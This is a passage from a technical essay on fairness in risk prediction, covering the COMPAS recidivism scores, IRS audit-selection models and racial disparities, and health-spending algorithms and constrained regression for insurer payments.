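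Predictive values support Northpointe on race but count against it on sex. ProPublica estimated that 47.5% of women with a high score reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) found that women with a score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five, with a similar difference across the whole range. Moving a common threshold cannot fix this, because any given score means a lower risk for a woman than for a man. Northpointe sells a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

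### The 998 extra reoffenders

Both sides had relied on faulty data. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) plotted the defendants by COMPAS screening date and found people who should have been excluded. The criminal records ended on 1 April 2016, so nobody screened after 1 April 2014 could have two full years of follow-up. ProPublica had dropped the people screened after that date who had not reoffended, but had kept the 998 who had.

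The rule behind this keeps every known two-year outcome, and among late-screened people a known outcome is always a new arrest, even though the rule looks sensible for each person separately. Suppose the county screens two people in September 2014. The police re-arrest the first one five months later, so her two-year outcome is already certain and it seems wasteful to discard her record. The second person has no new arrest by April 2016 but could still be arrested before September, so his outcome is right-censored and the rule drops his record.

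ProPublica's file contained 3,251 people who had reoffended within two years and 3,963 who had not, a reoffending rate of 45.1%. Removing the 998 extra reoffenders leaves 2,253 and lowers the rate to 36.2%. Barenstein recalculated the other measures for each race.

| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
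| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 28% | 48% | 49% |
| Share who reoffended, among medium or high scores | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| Share who did not reoffend, among low scores | 65% | 73% | 71% | 78% |

The false positive rate cannot change, because it is calculated only from people who did not reoffend and the correction removes none of them. For all races together it is 1,282 out of 3,963 in both files. The false negative rate is calculated only from reoffenders, and it changes little because the extra 998 had scores similar to the others'. Of the extra reoffenders, 62% had medium or high scores, compared with 63% of the others. Predictive values are calculated from both groups. Removing reoffenders with medium or high scores leaves the same number of false alarms but fewer correct predictions, so the share of people with those scores who reoffended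 falls.

ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds, but the predictive values that Northpointe defended get worse. After the correction, fewer than half of the white defendants with medium or high scores reoffended within two years, and the gap between the groups' predictive values grows from about four percentage points to six. Northpointe had reanalysed ProPublica's files without noticing the error.

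Barenstein's corrected counts contradict ProPublica's claim that COMPAS underestimated reoffending by white defendants. ProPublica had reported that COMPAS put 35% of white defendants in the higher-risk category although 39% reoffended, and 59% of Black defendants although only 51% did. With the corrected counts, 32% of white defendants were rated higher-risk and 30% reoffended, while for Black defendants the figures were 57% and 43%, a larger excess than ProPublica reported. The comparison was loose in any case, since a medium score does not imply that a defendant will probably reoffend.

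Barenstein also estimated the two-year rate with the Kaplan–Meier method, which can include the late-screened people. It gave 34% for the full data, 46% for ProPublica's two-year file and 37% for the corrected file. He attributes the three-point gap between the corrected file and the full data to the absence of everyone screened after April 2014. ProPublica had also dropped people who were screened earlier and had not reoffended, but whose time in jail left them with less than two years of freedom. The correction does not restore them, which may also contribute to the gap.

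### The same scores in a survival model

In the same article, ProPublica also fitted a Cox model to 10,314 defendants, which avoids this error. The model counted each person as at risk from the day of the COMPAS screening until a new offence or 1 April 2016, whichever came first, excluding time in custody. The analysis could therefore include people who were screened late and had not reoffended.

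People with high scores reoffended at 3.5 times the rate of people with low scores. The model's concordance index was 63.6% with the three labels and 66.4% with the ten-point score, which can also order people within a label. The index was 62.3% among Black defendants and 62.5% among white defendants.

On this measure, COMPAS performs similarly across the groups, ordering about 62% of comparable pairs correctly in each. Northpointe's own validation study cites a rule of thumb that puts this in the low to moderate range of 60% to 70%, below the satisfactory level of 70%.

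Two groups can have equal concordance and very unequal error rates, because concordance depends only on the order of people within each group. If COMPAS had a longer scale and added three points to every Black defendant's score, more Black defendants would cross any given threshold, but their order would be the same and their index would stay at 62.3%. The index also leaves out every pair of one Black and one white defendant.

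ProPublica then asked whether the labels separate people equally well in both groups. White defendants with high scores reoffended at 3.61 times the rate of white defendants with low scores, while for Black defendants the ratio was 2.99. The p-value for the difference was 0.0574, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, yet ProPublica concluded that the score "is performing differently among racial subgroups". This conclusion is too firm for a borderline result, especially since a similar analysis of COMPAS's separate violent-crime score found no significant difference.

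Each of the two ratios compares people of the same race, so neither shows whether Black defendants with high scores were less likely to reoffend than white defendants with high scores. The weights in ProPublica's model allow a comparison across races. The hazard for Black defendants was 1.32 times that for white defendants among those with low scores, 1.11 times among those with medium scores and 1.09 times among those with high scores. The ratio of high to low is smaller for Black defendants mainly because Black defendants with low scores reoffended more often than white defendants with low scores. By the standard of sufficiency, the low label understated the risk of re-arrest for Black defendants, whereas ProPublica's false positive rates had suggested that COMPAS overstated it.

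Han, Greenewald and Shah (2025), in *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms*, tested the difference within each label more carefully. They followed 8,690 of the defendants from their first release and applied the *log-rank test*, a standard way of comparing survival curves. For each day with a re-arrest, the test compares the number of white defendants re-arrested with the number expected if race made no difference. They added up these differences over time and took the largest deviation from zero, relative to its expected variation. They then shuffled the race labels 2,000 times to see how large a deviation chance alone would produce, which guards against finding a gap merely by checking many dates.

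Among defendants with low scores, they found that Black defendants were re-arrested sooner and more often. The difference in the share with a new arrest reached 6.5 percentage points. The gap was still detectable among people with exactly the same score, so it did not arise because Black defendants labeled low had more 4s and fewer 1s. After adjusting for other recorded characteristics, they found a hazard ratio of 1.25. They detected no difference among defendants with medium or high scores.

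The gap became statistically significant after about nine months, so an auditor would have passed the low label at six months but failed it at two years. The groups may have begun to diverge before the ninth month, when there were too few arrests to distinguish a difference from chance. A larger sample might have revealed it sooner.

Han and colleagues suggest that unequal access to housing, work and support after release may explain the gap, but they acknowledge that more intensive policing could also contribute. The court records cannot separate these explanations. If policing does contribute, a score could predict arrests more accurately by reflecting where the police make most of them.

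### Ranking people from different groups

Courts and agencies also use risk scores to decide who comes first. A county with fifty places on a support programme might offer them to the fifty people with the highest risk, in which case there is no fixed threshold. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, argue that auditors should examine how such scores rank people, including people from different groups.

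The usual measure of ranking for a yes-or-no outcome is the *AUC*, short for "area under the curve". It is the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, which makes it a relative of the concordance index without the times. Northpointe had cited similar AUCs for Black and white defendants as evidence of what it called accuracy equity. Kallus and Zhou objected that an AUC for each race leaves out all the mixed pairs, as the concordance index does. They proposed a cross-group version, the *xAUC*:

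xAUC(a, b) = P(R⁺ of group a > R⁻ of group b).

Here R⁺ is the risk score of a random person who reoffends, and R⁻ is that of a random person who does not. The xAUC disparity is the difference between the measure's two directions. In Kallus and Zhou's formula, high scores mean safety and not reoffending is the positive outcome. Reversing both, as here, leaves every probability the same. *FairPOT* (2025) uses the absolute xAUC disparity as its test of fairness, and other researchers have extended xAUC to censored times.

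Kallus and Zhou wanted a finer scale than ten points, so they trained their own model on 6,167 people from the COMPAS data. Their results therefore describe a score similar to COMPAS, not COMPAS itself. Each cell gives the probability that the model ranks the reoffender as a greater risk than the non-reoffender.

| | Black non-reoffender | White non-reoffender |
|---|---|---|
| Black reoffender | 0.737 | 0.813 |
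| White reoffender | 0.604 | 0.701 |

The model's AUC is slightly higher for Black defendants (0.737) than for white defendants (0.701). In mixed pairs, where one defendant is Black, the other is white and only one reoffends, the model orders them correctly 81% of the time if the Black defendant reoffends but only 60% of the time if the white defendant does. Guessing would achieve 50%. A different learning method, designed to optimise rankings, produced almost the same disparity.

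Kallus and Zhou also compared reoffenders of each race with all non-reoffenders, and non-reoffenders of each race with all reoffenders. The model ranked white reoffenders above non-reoffenders 64% of the time and Black reoffenders 77% of the time, a gap of about 13 points. The corresponding gap for non-reoffenders was about 8 points. On these data, the disparity came more from low scores for white reoffenders than from high scores for Black non-reoffenders.

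Northpointe's point about base rates applies here too. The xAUC compares a random reoffender with a random non-reoffender, so it does not depend directly on how many of each a group contains. But if one group has more high-risk people, its non-reoffenders will tend to have higher scores, since many of them were at high risk but happened not to reoffend.

A small invented example can show whether this is enough to produce a large disparity. Suppose everyone has either a 60% or a 20% chance of reoffending, no better prediction is possible, and the score reports these chances exactly. Each group has 100 people. In the first group, 50 people have the higher risk, and in the second, 25 do.

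| | Reoffend, score 60% | Reoffend, score 20% | Do not reoffend, score 60% | Do not reoffend, score 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 30 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Second group | 15 | 15 | 10 | 60 |

The base rates are 40% in the first group and 30% in the second. Counting a tie as half a success, the AUC is 0.71 in the first group and 0.68 in the second. A reoffender from the first group outranks a non-reoffender from the second with probability 0.80, while a reoffender from the second outranks a non-reoffender from the first with probability 0.58. This disparity of 0.22 is as large as the one Kallus and Zhou found, although the score here is accurate about every person's risk.

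An xAUC disparity alone therefore doesn't show that a ranking is faulty. Corbett-Davies and Goel make the same objection to AUCs in general and to error rates, which differed in the diabetes example for this reason. A similar problem arises even when scores are continuous rather than cut into categories. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves that, apart from trivial cases, a score calibrated within groups cannot also give the two groups equal average scores both among reoffenders and among non-reoffenders.

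Kallus and Zhou largely concede the point. They show that if scores follow bell curves with equal spread, and reoffenders and non-reoffenders receive equal weight, the direction of the disparity depends only on which group has the higher average scores. Someone who calls the disparity wrong has to believe that a Black person and a white person who will not reoffend should face similar risks of being ranked too high, even if their groups' base rates differ. That is a moral position rather than a finding about the model's quality, and it is a reasonable one for a person who loses a place or gets stricter supervision because of the ranking.

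The objection also has a weakness, because it takes the base rates from arrest records. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that Black and white people who commit the same offence can have different chances of arrest, particularly for minor crimes such as drug use. Part of the difference in base rates may therefore reflect policing. If so, even a score that predicts arrests perfectly would overstate how much more often Black defendants offend. They see no easy solution, but report that practitioners often predict arrests for violent crime instead, which researchers believe are less distorted.

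Equalising the xAUC is technically easy. Kallus and Zhou adjusted the scores of Black defendants with a single curve, chosen to bring the xAUCs in the two directions closer together, and got 0.724 and 0.716. The overall AUC fell only from 0.743 to 0.730. But the original scores were well calibrated in both groups, so after the adjustment the same score would no longer mean the same risk of re-arrest in each. Kallus and Zhou present the adjustment to illustrate how much equality would distort the scores, and they recommend using xAUC to diagnose a model rather than to adjust it.

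## Tax audits: predicting whether someone underreports, or by how much

The error on a tax return can be ten dollars or ten million, whereas a defendant is either re-arrested or not. The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), audits fewer than 1% of individual returns each year. Since the 1970s, it has used classification models to help choose which returns to audit. These models predict who has misreported rather than how much they owe.

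Suppose the IRS has time to audit only one of two taxpayers. Taxpayer A has a 60% chance of owing $500 more than she reported, and B has a 20% chance of owing $20,000 more. A classifier and a regression model would rank them differently even if both models were perfectly accurate. The classifier ranks them by the chance of underreporting, so it puts A first. The regression model ranks them by the expected amount underreported, which is 0.6 × $500 = $300 for A and 0.2 × $20,000 = $4,000 for B, so it puts B first.

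If the IRS audited 100 people like A, it would expect to recover $30,000 and find that 40 of them owed nothing more. If it audited 100 people like B, it would expect to recover $400,000 and find that 80 owed nothing more. If people like A tend to be poor and people like B tend to be rich, the choice of what to predict also determines which income group gets audited. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) measured this effect using IRS records.

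### Vertical equity

Most of the fairness definitions described so far concern *horizontal equity*, the principle that institutions should treat similar people similarly. Public finance also has *vertical equity*, the principle that institutions should treat people differently, and to the right degree, when they differ in a relevant way. For tax audits, the relevant difference is income.

Black and colleagues give two main reasons why audit rates should rise with income. First, audits take people's time and money and cause them worry, which policymakers may want to spare the poor. Second, rich taxpayers misreport more. In the IRS's data, the share of people who underreport their tax by more than $200 rises with income, and the average amount underreported is largest in the top tenth by income.

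The IRS's actual audits did not follow this pattern. In 2014 it audited the lowest earners at a higher rate than every other group except people with incomes of nearly $1 million. Budget cuts had reduced audits of the rich most sharply. Between 2010 and 2016, the audit rate for people earning $1 million to $5 million fell from about 8% to 2.2%.

To turn vertical equity into something measurable, Black and colleagues divided taxpayers into ten equal groups by reported income. Their first test is *monotonicity*, which requires that the audit rate never fall as income rises. For any two income groups b and b′,

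b ≥ b′ implies P(audit | b) ≥ P(audit | b′).

Monotonicity is a weak requirement, since auditing every income group at the same rate satisfies it. The second test compares a model's audits with those of an *oracle*, an imaginary selector that knows how much everyone has underreported and audits the largest amounts first. Neither test determines the "right degree". Black and colleagues acknowledge that this would take a fuller analysis of what audits cost taxpayers and how much they deter evasion.

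### From probabilities to dollars

The study used a stratified random sample of about 72,000 returns from 2010 to 2014, which the IRS had checked almost line by line. Ordinary audit files would have been a poor substitute because they cover only people the agency already suspected. For each return, the misreport is the true tax minus the reported tax, so a positive number means underreporting. The classifiers predicted whether the misreport exceeded $200, and the regression models predicted its size. Black and colleagues then ranked taxpayers by each model's predictions and selected the top 0.644%, the average audit rate in those years, or about 1.1 million audits a year nationally.

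They used three kinds of model. *Linear discriminant analysis* scores each return with a weighted sum of its features and resembles the IRS's traditional method. A *random forest* averages the predictions of many decision trees, and *gradient boosting* adds trees one at a time to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The last two can capture much more complicated patterns than the first. In the table, the *no-change rate* is the share of audits that find no underreporting above $200.

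| Model | Ranks taxpayers by | Yearly revenue | No-change rate | Yearly cost to the IRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | probability | $6.07 billion | 12.8% | $0.21 billion |
| Random forest | probability | $3.05 billion | 3.5% | $0.08 billion |
| Gradient boosting | probability | $4.05 billion | 4.2% | $0.08 billion |
| Random forest | amount | $10.22 billion | 23.3% | $0.50 billion |
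| Gradient boosting | amount | $10.20 billion | 20.0% | $0.50 billion |
| Oracle | true amount | $29.40 billion | 0% | $0.33 billion |

Only 3.5% of the audits selected by the random forest classifier find nothing, but almost all of them are of people with lower-middle and middle incomes, and none are of people in the top fifth. Audits selected by the simpler linear model collect twice as much money, and the audit rate rises roughly with income. Black and colleagues suggest that misreporting by high earners is harder to predict with confidence, so a flexible classifier that selects the most certain cases selects people with lower incomes.

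When the random forest predicted amounts instead, its audits shifted towards high earners, and the audit rate rose almost steadily with income. Revenue per audit more than tripled, from about $2,700 to about $9,100. The model's audits were distributed across income groups much like the oracle's, but only 23% of the taxpayers it selected were also selected by the oracle.

Predicting amounts also subjects more honest taxpayers to audits. At 1.1 million audits a year, the higher no-change rate means that about 262,000 people would go through an audit that finds nothing substantial, compared with about 39,000 under the classifier. An agency that cares most about leaving compliant people alone would have a reason to keep predicting probabilities.

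A higher threshold can make a classifier more sensitive to amounts. If only debts above $10,000 count, A's probability drops to zero while B's stays at 20%. Black and colleagues tried this with the random forest. A threshold of $1,000 changed little, and one of $5,000 shifted audits even further towards low earners. At $10,000, the audits shifted almost entirely to high earners and brought in $10.1 billion, nearly as much as regression. A yes-or-no target can therefore produce results close to regression's, but only at a threshold that nobody could have picked without looking at the amounts.

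Black and colleagues object that this classifier had a no-change rate of 64%. That figure may not be comparable with the others, because their formula counts an audit as "no change" if the misreported amount is below the threshold in use. An audit that uncovered $9,000 would therefore count as "no change".

### Fairness constraints on the classifier

The usual remedy in research on fairness is to keep the classifier and add a constraint. There was some reason to hope that this would help. Take an income group of n people, m of whom misreport. If the IRS audits a share β of the misreporters and a share α of everyone else, it conducts βm + α(n − m) audits in that group. Separation requires α and β to be the same in every group. For two groups of equal size, the difference in the number of audits is then

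(β − α)(m₂ − m₁).

If the IRS audits misreporters at a higher rate than compliant people, the group with more misreporters gets more audits. Misreporting rises with income, so audits should too.

In practice, the constraints worked badly. The unconstrained random forest classifier raised $3.05 billion. It raised $2.75 billion under demographic parity across income groups, $0.69 billion when misreporters in every group had to have the same chance of an audit (Cole's rule from college admissions), and $0.53 billion under separation. Black and colleagues trained the constrained models on a smaller sample, but this does not explain the lower revenue, because an unconstrained forest trained on a sample of that size raised $3.19 billion.

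The audits did not even satisfy the fairness constraints. The training method enforces the constraints over all of a model's yes-or-no predictions, and on the training data those predictions met them. The model with demographic parity, for instance, flagged between 35% and 37% of each income group. But the IRS can audit only the top 0.644% of the ranking, and the method does not guarantee that the constraints hold there. Within those audits, the model trained to catch an equal share of misreporters in each income group caught 3.4% of those in the lowest group and 0.9% of those in the second highest. Hutchinson and Mitchell's warning about models that are fair only at a default threshold applies here almost exactly.

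Black and colleagues also imposed monotonicity directly on the final list of audits, which cost only $50 million. The resulting list audited the top seven income groups at identical rates, the minimum that the rule allowed for the richest, and still raised less than a third as much money as regression did. The experiment therefore shows that constraints on the predictions can be expensive and fail to achieve their aim when the agency acts on only a tiny part of the ranking, but not that every constraint is expensive.

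### Race and the choice of what to measure

The classification target alone does not explain why the IRS audited so many poor people, because the linear model, the closest to the agency's traditional method, did not produce that pattern. The excess audits were largely of people who claimed the *Earned Income Tax Credit* (EITC), a benefit for workers on low and middle incomes. The credit, worth up to $6,143 in 2014, is *refundable*, which means the government pays it even to people who owe no tax.

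In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined 148 million returns for 2014 and about 780,000 audits. They estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The IRS does not collect data on race, so its selection models could not use race directly.

The researchers had no record of race either, so they estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from first name F, surname S and neighbourhood G:

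P(Black | F, S, G) ∝ P(F | Black) × P(S | Black) × P(G | Black) × P(Black).

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The formula assumes that names and neighbourhoods are unrelated among people of the same race. This is probably false, but a version using only neighbourhood gave similar results.

They then calculated the disparity in two ways. The first counts a taxpayer with a 70% probability of being Black as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one. This mixes the two groups and gives audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for non-Black taxpayers. The second fits a straight line relating audits to the probability of being Black and uses its values at probabilities of one and zero as the two rates, which gives 1.71% and 0.36%. To check the direction of the errors, Elzayn and colleagues matched 2.5 million taxpayers with North Carolina voter records that include race.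 The first method understated the gap and the second overstated it, so the true gap should lie between the two estimates.

Black taxpayers claim the EITC more often, but that accounts for only part of the disparity. Among EITC claimants, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others. The gap also remained among claimants who had underreported by similar amounts, so the audits failed separation as well as demographic parity.

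To find the cause, Elzayn and colleagues used the random audits to simulate audits of EITC claimants with different targets. They kept the overall audit rate at its 2014 level of 1.45%. The rates below come from the first of their two methods.

| How the audits are chosen | Black claimants | Other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% |
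| True total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| True overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |

The disparity reverses when the target is all underreported tax instead of overclaimed refundable credits. The IRS's main programme for auditing EITC claimants looks for overclaimed credits, and the simulation with that target produces audit rates close to the agency's actual rates.

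The two targets identify different mistakes. Large credit overclaims often involve a child who does not qualify. This error appears on an estimated 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of other claimants' returns. Elzayn and colleagues suspect that family structure contributes, because Black Americans marry at lower rates and the rules bar people from claiming an unmarried partner's child. The largest amounts of total underreporting come from business owners who hide so much income that they appear poor enough for the credit. These owners are disproportionately non-Black.

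All four simulated selections rank people by dollars, so replacing classification with regression would not remove the racial disparity. To check this, Elzayn and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether errors exceeded $100. Compared with regression, classification raised the audit rate of Black claimants relative to others when the target was total underreporting, but lowered it when the target was overclaimed credits. A model can accurately predict an amount that is the wrong target, just as medical cost can be a misleading target for a programme meant to help the sick.

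The choice of target explains only part of the gap. Choosing audits with perfect knowledge of every overclaimed credit would produce a gap of 1.1 percentage points, but the actual gap was about 2.0. Prediction errors probably account for some of the rest. The IRS uses birth records to check whether a claimant is related to a child, and the father's identity is missing for 54% of children on Black claimants' returns, compared with 37% on others'. A father missing from these records may look suspicious even if he is entitled to the credit. IRS confidentiality rules kept Elzayn and colleagues from publishing how much such details matter in the agency's own model.

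### Cheap audits, expensive audits and other aims

The case for pursuing large amounts weakens when audits differ in cost. Suppose it costs the IRS $20 to audit A by letter and $800 to audit B in person, and each dollar spent brings in $15 from A but only $5 from B. With a budget of $8,000, the IRS could audit 400 people like A and expect $120,000, or ten people like B and expect $40,000.

Black and colleagues found the same reversal when they replaced the limit on the number of audits with a budget of $125 million, roughly what they estimate the IRS spent. Audits in the top income group cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest audits. If the IRS chose the returns with the highest predicted yield per dollar of audit cost, it would audit low earners almost exclusively, whichever model it used, including the regression models. If it ignored cost and audited returns in the order the regression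 model ranked them until the budget ran out, it would collect $2.2 billion, less than the $3.7 billion it would collect using the random forest classifier.

The case for low-income audits depends partly on budget and policy. Auditing B still brings in $3,200 more than it costs, so it would be worth auditing B too if the budget were larger. The low cost of letter audits also comes partly from policy, because the IRS treats a failure to reply as an admission. Black and colleagues cite research on EITC letter audits in which taxpayers lost up to 75% of cases because they didn't reply, the mail was undeliverable or their answer was insufficient. Some of the revenue from cheap audits may therefore come from people who were entitled to the money.

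Cost matters less among EITC claimants. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that an audit costs about $370 on average for claimants with substantial business income and $23 for the others. Targeting total underreporting would raise the share of audits in the first category from 3% to 93% and examination costs almost tenfold, but the additional tax detected would far exceed the additional cost. The IRS might still have to conduct fewer audits in the short run because it has a limited number of examiners who can handle business accounts.

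Enforcement also has aims other than revenue. If the IRS audited only people with large expected debts, everyone else could underpay a little with almost no risk. Black and colleagues leave the effect on deterrence to later work. Some people may regard wrongly paid benefits as a more urgent problem than unpaid taxes. *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the improper payment rate for refundable credits rose from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5% in 2025, or about $28.1 billion. That is a reason to keep checking credits, but a dollar of overclaimed credit costs the government the same as a dollar of hidden income. Many observers blame the errors on complicated eligibility rules, which audits do not simplify.

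### Changes at the IRS since 2023

The racial disparity became public in January 2023, when the researchers released an early version of their study. In a letter to the Senate that May, the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, accepted that the agency might be auditing Black taxpayers at disproportionate rates. He wrote that the IRS was considering "optimizing on broader tax issues rather than focusing on EITC overclaims", which is essentially the change of target that the simulations support.

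The IRS (2023) announced more modest steps in September. It would substantially reduce letter audits of refundable credits in the 2024 fiscal year, and it had changed how its risk scores use information about where children live. It was also testing two other ways of selecting EITC returns, though Werfel did not specify whether either targeted total underreporting. Fewer EITC audits should narrow the overall racial gap even if selection among claimants remains just as unequal.

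Outside reviewers have had trouble judging the results. A subcommittee that advises the Treasury Department (2024) called the changes promising but could not assess them thoroughly. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found no evidence that the IRS had comprehensively reviewed the rules and filters in its main selection system, according to FedScoop's *IRS's AI system to flag returns for audit may include unintended bias*. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) confirmed the cut in audits in *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (May 2025). TIGTA found that the IRS did not yet have results from its efforts and recommended that the agency define measures of success in reducing the disparity.

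Audits still fall mainly on people with the highest and lowest incomes. *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (Hood, September 2026) reported that people with middle incomes were the least likely to be audited.

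## Health spending: choosing the outcome and balancing the errors

American hospitals use predictions of medical costs to decide which patients get extra help, and regulators use them to decide how much to pay insurers. When the predictions are too low for a group, its members may miss out on care or become unattractive to insurers. The predictions can be too low because cost is a poor measure of what people need, or because the model underestimates the cost.

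### Accurate about cost, wrong about illness

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a commercial algorithm that selects patients for care management programmes, which offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments to people with complex illnesses. By industry estimates, such tools cover about 200 million Americans a year. At the hospital studied, patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th. The algorithm predicted each patient's total medical costs from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race.

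The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The scores were close to calibrated for cost within each group. At the median score, later costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Diagnoses depend partly on how often people see a doctor, but laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score.

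Write R for the score, C for the cost and H for the number of active conditions. The findings are then roughly that

E[C | R, Black] = E[C | R, white], but E[H | R, Black] > E[H | R, white].

Both can be true because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. With the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Suppose hospitals spend $4,000 per condition on white patients and $3,200 on Black patients. A prediction of $16,000 that is correct to the dollar then corresponds to four conditions for a white patient and five for a Black patient, so predicting costs more accurately would not close this gap.

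All the patients had insurance, so lack of coverage does not explain the difference in spending. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, including difficulty with transport, competing demands from work and childcare, distrust of the health system and doctors' biases. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

The researchers simulated a correction to estimate how many Black patients the programme missed. They replaced white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No hospital could carry out this correction, because it uses each patient's actual number of conditions, which nobody knows in advance.

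In a more realistic test, the researchers trained three new models in the same way, each to predict a different outcome, and looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

| Outcome predicted | Black share of top 3% | Share of all costs in top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
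| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the outcome nearly doubled the Black share without any fairness constraint. The doctors who reviewed the scores made much less difference. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the programme had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

The algorithm's manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on an index that combines predicted health and predicted cost. Under the original algorithm, Black patients in this data had 48,772 more active conditions than white patients with the same scores. The new index cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

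Illness may not be the ideal outcome either. Health systems assume that the sickest patients gain most from the programme, but the study did not test this. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents a method for choosing the least biased of several outcomes, which people must still propose, and reports that it worked on this problem with only 1,024 patients.

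### Paying insurers for expected costs

Cost is the right thing to predict when the aim is to cover an insurer's expenses. Many countries limit how much more insurers can charge sick people, so regulators compensate insurers that enrol them. In the United States, this system, called *risk adjustment*, covers Medicare Advantage (the private plans within the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people) and the marketplaces created by the Affordable Care Act. The payment formula predicts each member's spending from age, sex and diagnoses. It uses ordinary regression, which chooses the weights that minimise the sum of squared errors.

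Suppose people with mental illness cost $10,000 a year on average and the formula pays $8,000. An insurer then loses an average of $2,000 a year on each of them. It can discourage them from joining by leaving certain drugs or specialists out of its plan. Zink and Rose (2019) cite evidence that insurers adjust their plans this way in *Fair Regression for Health Care Spending*.

Demographic parity would make no sense here, because sick people really do cost more. Zink and Rose instead compare errors. The *mean residual* of a group g with n_g members is

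m_g = (1/n_g) Σ (Ŷᵢ − Yᵢ), summed over the members of g.

This residual is predicted spending minus actual spending, the opposite of Cleary's order, so a negative value means the formula pays too little. A mean residual of zero is also a weaker requirement than Cleary's rule, because errors at different levels of spending can cancel out.

Let m_c be the mean residual of everyone outside the group. Zink and Rose compare ordinary regression with five alternatives. Three still minimise the sum of squared errors, Σ(Yₖ − Ŷₖ)², but add a constraint:

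- *Zero-mean constraint*: m_g = 0.
- *Partial constraint*: m_g equals a fraction α of its value under ordinary regression.
- *Covariance constraint*: the covariance between group membership and Y − Ŷ, a measure of how far the two move together, must be below a limit c.

The other two add a penalty to the sum of squared errors, and the number λ sets its weight:

- *Penalty on the difference*: minimise Σ(Yₖ − Ŷₖ)² + λ(m_g − m_c)².
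- *Penalty on underpayment*: minimise Σ(Yₖ − Ŷₖ)² − λm_g.

The covariance equals the difference in mean residuals, m_c − m_g, multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the group's share of the population. Zink and Rose's printed constraint omits a division by the number of people, which would make every limit they tried practically zero. That may be why all the limits gave the same result.

The methods were tested on 100,000 people with private insurance, using age, sex and 62 diagnosis variables from 2015 to predict spending in 2016. The group of interest was people with a diagnosed mental health or substance use disorder, who made up 13.8% of the sample and spent $11,520 on average, compared with $5,880 for everyone else. R² is the share of the variation in individual spending that the predictions explain.

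| Method | R² | Mean residual, mental health group | Mean residual, everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 12.9% | −$1,872 | +$293 |
| Penalty on the difference | 12.8% | −$1,208 | +$188 |
| Partial constraint (α = 0.2) | 12.6% | −$411 | +$62 |
| Penalty on underpayment | 12.5% | −$232 | +$34 |
| Zero-mean or covariance constraint | 12.4% | −$46 | +$4 |

The strictest methods removed 98% of the underpayment and lowered R² by only half a percentage point. A little underpayment remains because Zink and Rose tested the formula on people whose records they had not used to fit it.

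The penalty on underpayment needs a careful choice of λ, because subtracting λm_g favors higher payments to the group even after the underpayment is gone. Results were good with λ at 10,000, but at 30,000 the formula heavily overpaid for the group and R² fell to 9%. The penalty on the difference, by contrast, is squared, so it grows with errors in either direction.

The small loss of R² is only weak reassurance, because individual medical spending varies so much that errors of a few hundred dollars barely change R². *Improving risk equalization with constrained regression* (Van Kleef, McGuire and colleagues, 2016) studied nearly the whole Dutch population, whose annual spending per person has a standard deviation of about 6,600 euros. In that population, adding 300 euros to a random half of the predictions and subtracting 300 from the rest would lower R² by only about 0.2 percentage points.

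The constraint can also make predictions worse than using the overall average for everyone. In one of Zink and Rose's simulations with 1,000 people, it reduced R² from 56% to −33.5%. They attribute such failures to regressions that leave out the true relationships between the variables. The group's shortfall was also large compared with the normal spread of outcomes in that simulation, whereas it was small in the insurance data.

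### Errors that cancel out

A constraint cannot direct money to a group's members individually unless the formula has a variable that identifies them. Often it has none. Van Kleef and colleagues found that the Dutch formula underpaid by 1,231 euros a year for people who had used home care the year before. The government did not want to add home care use to the formula, because insurers would then profit from encouraging more of it. The constraint gets around this by changing the weights on variables already in the formula. If x̄_gj is the group's average on variable j and b_j is that variable's weight, the zero-mean constraint requires that

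Σ b_j x̄_gj = the group's average spending.

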